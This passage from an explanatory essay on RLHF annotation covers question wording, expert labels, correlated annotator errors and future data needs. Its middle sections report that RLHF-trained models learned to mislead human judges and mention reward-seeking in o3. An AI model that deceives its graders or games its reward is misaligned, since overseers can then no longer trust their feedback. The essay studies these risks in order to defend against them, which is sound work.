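- **Showing the numbers:** subjects saw each route's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. With about 40 people in each group, both displays had a clear effect. A developer can't normally do this, because it requires knowing the true reward already.
- **Training:** subjects learned one of the rules and practised it. With ten people in each group, this also worked for both rules. When subjects then moved to a different game, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the other rule, which takes more calculation, had tired people out.
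- **Rewording the question:** asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which one the subject preferred had a small but statistically significant effect. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not. These groups had nine people each.

In most cases, the reward functions learned from the changed choices led to better play. One exception was training on the points rule, which shifted people's choices as intended but made the learned reward function worse. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question moved people significantly towards a rule the researchers weren't targeting. A developer should therefore try new wording on a small group before ordering thousands of labels.

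Whether annotators judge results or decisions hardly matters for a single chat response, but it can matter a great deal for AI agents that work through many steps. If a coding agent skips its tests and the program happens to work, an annotator who judges results will approve, but one who judges decisions won't. The experiment used no language models, so the size of the effect for them is unknown, but rewording the question for annotators costs almost nothing.

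### Tools and experts

The best evidence for giving annotators tools is still the test by Liu and colleagues, but it combined search engines, language models and written guidance, so it doesn't show which one to pay for. If annotators rely on a language model that shares the judge's misconceptions, they lose some of the independence that is the main reason for hiring people.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, 2025) makes the most dramatic claim for expert labels. The researchers replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, and a model with 3.25 billion parameters then agreed with experts 55% to 65% better. The experiment used 220 to 400 times fewer labels; the 10,000 in the title refers to Google's production systems. At $1.30 per crowdsourced label, the switch would save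 money even if each expert label cost $280.

Accuracy alone can't explain a reduction of that size, because one perfect label could replace 220 labels with random errors only if the crowd were right just 53% of the time or so. Google also changed which items people labelled, choosing cases near the decision boundary, where the model was unsure, so some of the reduction came from active learning. The crowd may also have followed a different standard from the experts, in which case more crowdsourced labels would never have closed the gap. The comparison supports combining experts with active learning, but doesn't show whether experts are worth hiring for randomly chosen pairs.

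Developers can also reduce the effect of random errors without experts. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* shows that a model trained on enough noisy labels can be more accurate than the people who gave them. Developers can then relabel the data with that model and retrain on the new labels. This works because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so it doesn't protect against errors that annotators share.

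### When annotators are wrong together

The formula for the value of a label no longer holds when annotators are right less than half the time on some kind of pair. If they are right 80% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth, where the wrong answer sounds more confident, their overall accuracy is 75%, which looks acceptable. With enough labels, a reward model will get the first nine right and the tenth wrong, and more labels will reinforce the mistake. Training the policy then rewards confident wrong answers, so they become more common than one in ten.

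If better annotators are right 60% of the time on that tenth of the pairs, overall accuracy rises by only 3 points, to 78%. By the formula, this makes each label worth about 25% more, but the real gain is far larger because the reward model now learns the right answer on every kind of pair. Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two groups of annotators.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested annotators on generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. The annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness affected how well they recognised errors. Their overall scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper suggests using trained and well-motivated annotators, or several per item. Using several would help only if some of them aren't swayed by an assertive tone.

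In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that training can lead models to exploit such weaknesses. They trained models with standard RLHF, without trying to make them deceptive, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The trained models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

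This means that annotators who were accurate at the start of training can become inaccurate without changing how they judge, because the policy writes the responses they judge and training steers it towards the ones they misjudge. Learning theory has a similar worst case, in which an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos shows that a learner can guarantee an error below 5% only if the adversary controls less than about 4.8% of the examples, however many there are. A policy in training is a much weaker adversary, but unlike random error, it is steered towards annotators' mistakes.

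The experiments described earlier that found reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 did not involve human annotators. But if models behave the same way when people grade them, a capable policy could learn what hurried annotators fail to check.

Some remedies cost little. Lambert notes that excessive length and formatting are easier to detect and correct during training than flattery, because people like flattery and instructions to annotators may not mention it. He also relays a question from the AI researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should label the responses. An annotator who has just stated an opinion may favour the response that agrees with it. Having someone else label the responses avoids this problem, but it makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

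Beyond that, the developer has to pay for checking, either by giving annotators more time or by hiring experts. This is worth almost any reasonable price on pairs where ordinary annotators are right less than half the time, and very little on the rest. To find those pairs, the developer can have experts recheck a few hundred ordinary labels and measure accuracy separately for each kind of prompt and response. The check has to include recent responses from the policy, since new ways of misleading people would appear there.

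### How much human data will alignment need?

Developers can check every label carefully only if there aren't too many. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the gold-reward experiments, asked how much alignment data developers will need in the long run. If they need a lot, they will have to delegate the work and invest in recruitment, training, clear instructions and defences against sabotage. If they need very little, they can examine each example closely, and perhaps even consult the public about it. He expected developers to use a large amount of ordinary data and a small amount of very good data.

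Hilton gave several reasons to expect the amount of data needed to fall. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and quality may matter most in the last few rounds of training. A model that already understands what people want might need only a short instruction to act on it. But reinforcement learning gets little information from each reward, and smarter models will take on more specialised work that needs its own supervision. Explaining the evaluation process to a model could reduce the data it needs but might also help it exploit the process.

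One commenter objected to treating alignment as a matter of data quality. He argued that unlimited perfect labels would solve many problems, but that a real solution has to work with data people can obtain and account for how the model will generalise from it. He thought a few hundred hours of human feedback was a good target. Hilton replied that RLHF projects already used thousands of hours, and that developers would probably accept spending more than 1% of their training costs on alignment.

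Another commenter pointed out that many policies can fit the same labels equally well, and only some of them are good. A policy that seeks reward can fit them as well as one that tries to help, and better annotators can't tell the two apart unless someone also designs comparisons in which the policies would behave differently.

Mallen and Belrose's tests on exam questions support Hilton's first reason, at least for simple tasks. It is much less clear whether that reason holds for judging several days of an agent's work, because the annotators may not know the right answer themselves.

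Money is unlikely to stop the largest developers from hiring expert annotators. One per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 is $188 million. At $90 an hour plus the vendor's share, that would pay for about 1.4 million hours of expert work, hundreds of times what an RLHF project used in 2022. Finding enough experts and checking that they are right would be much harder than paying them.
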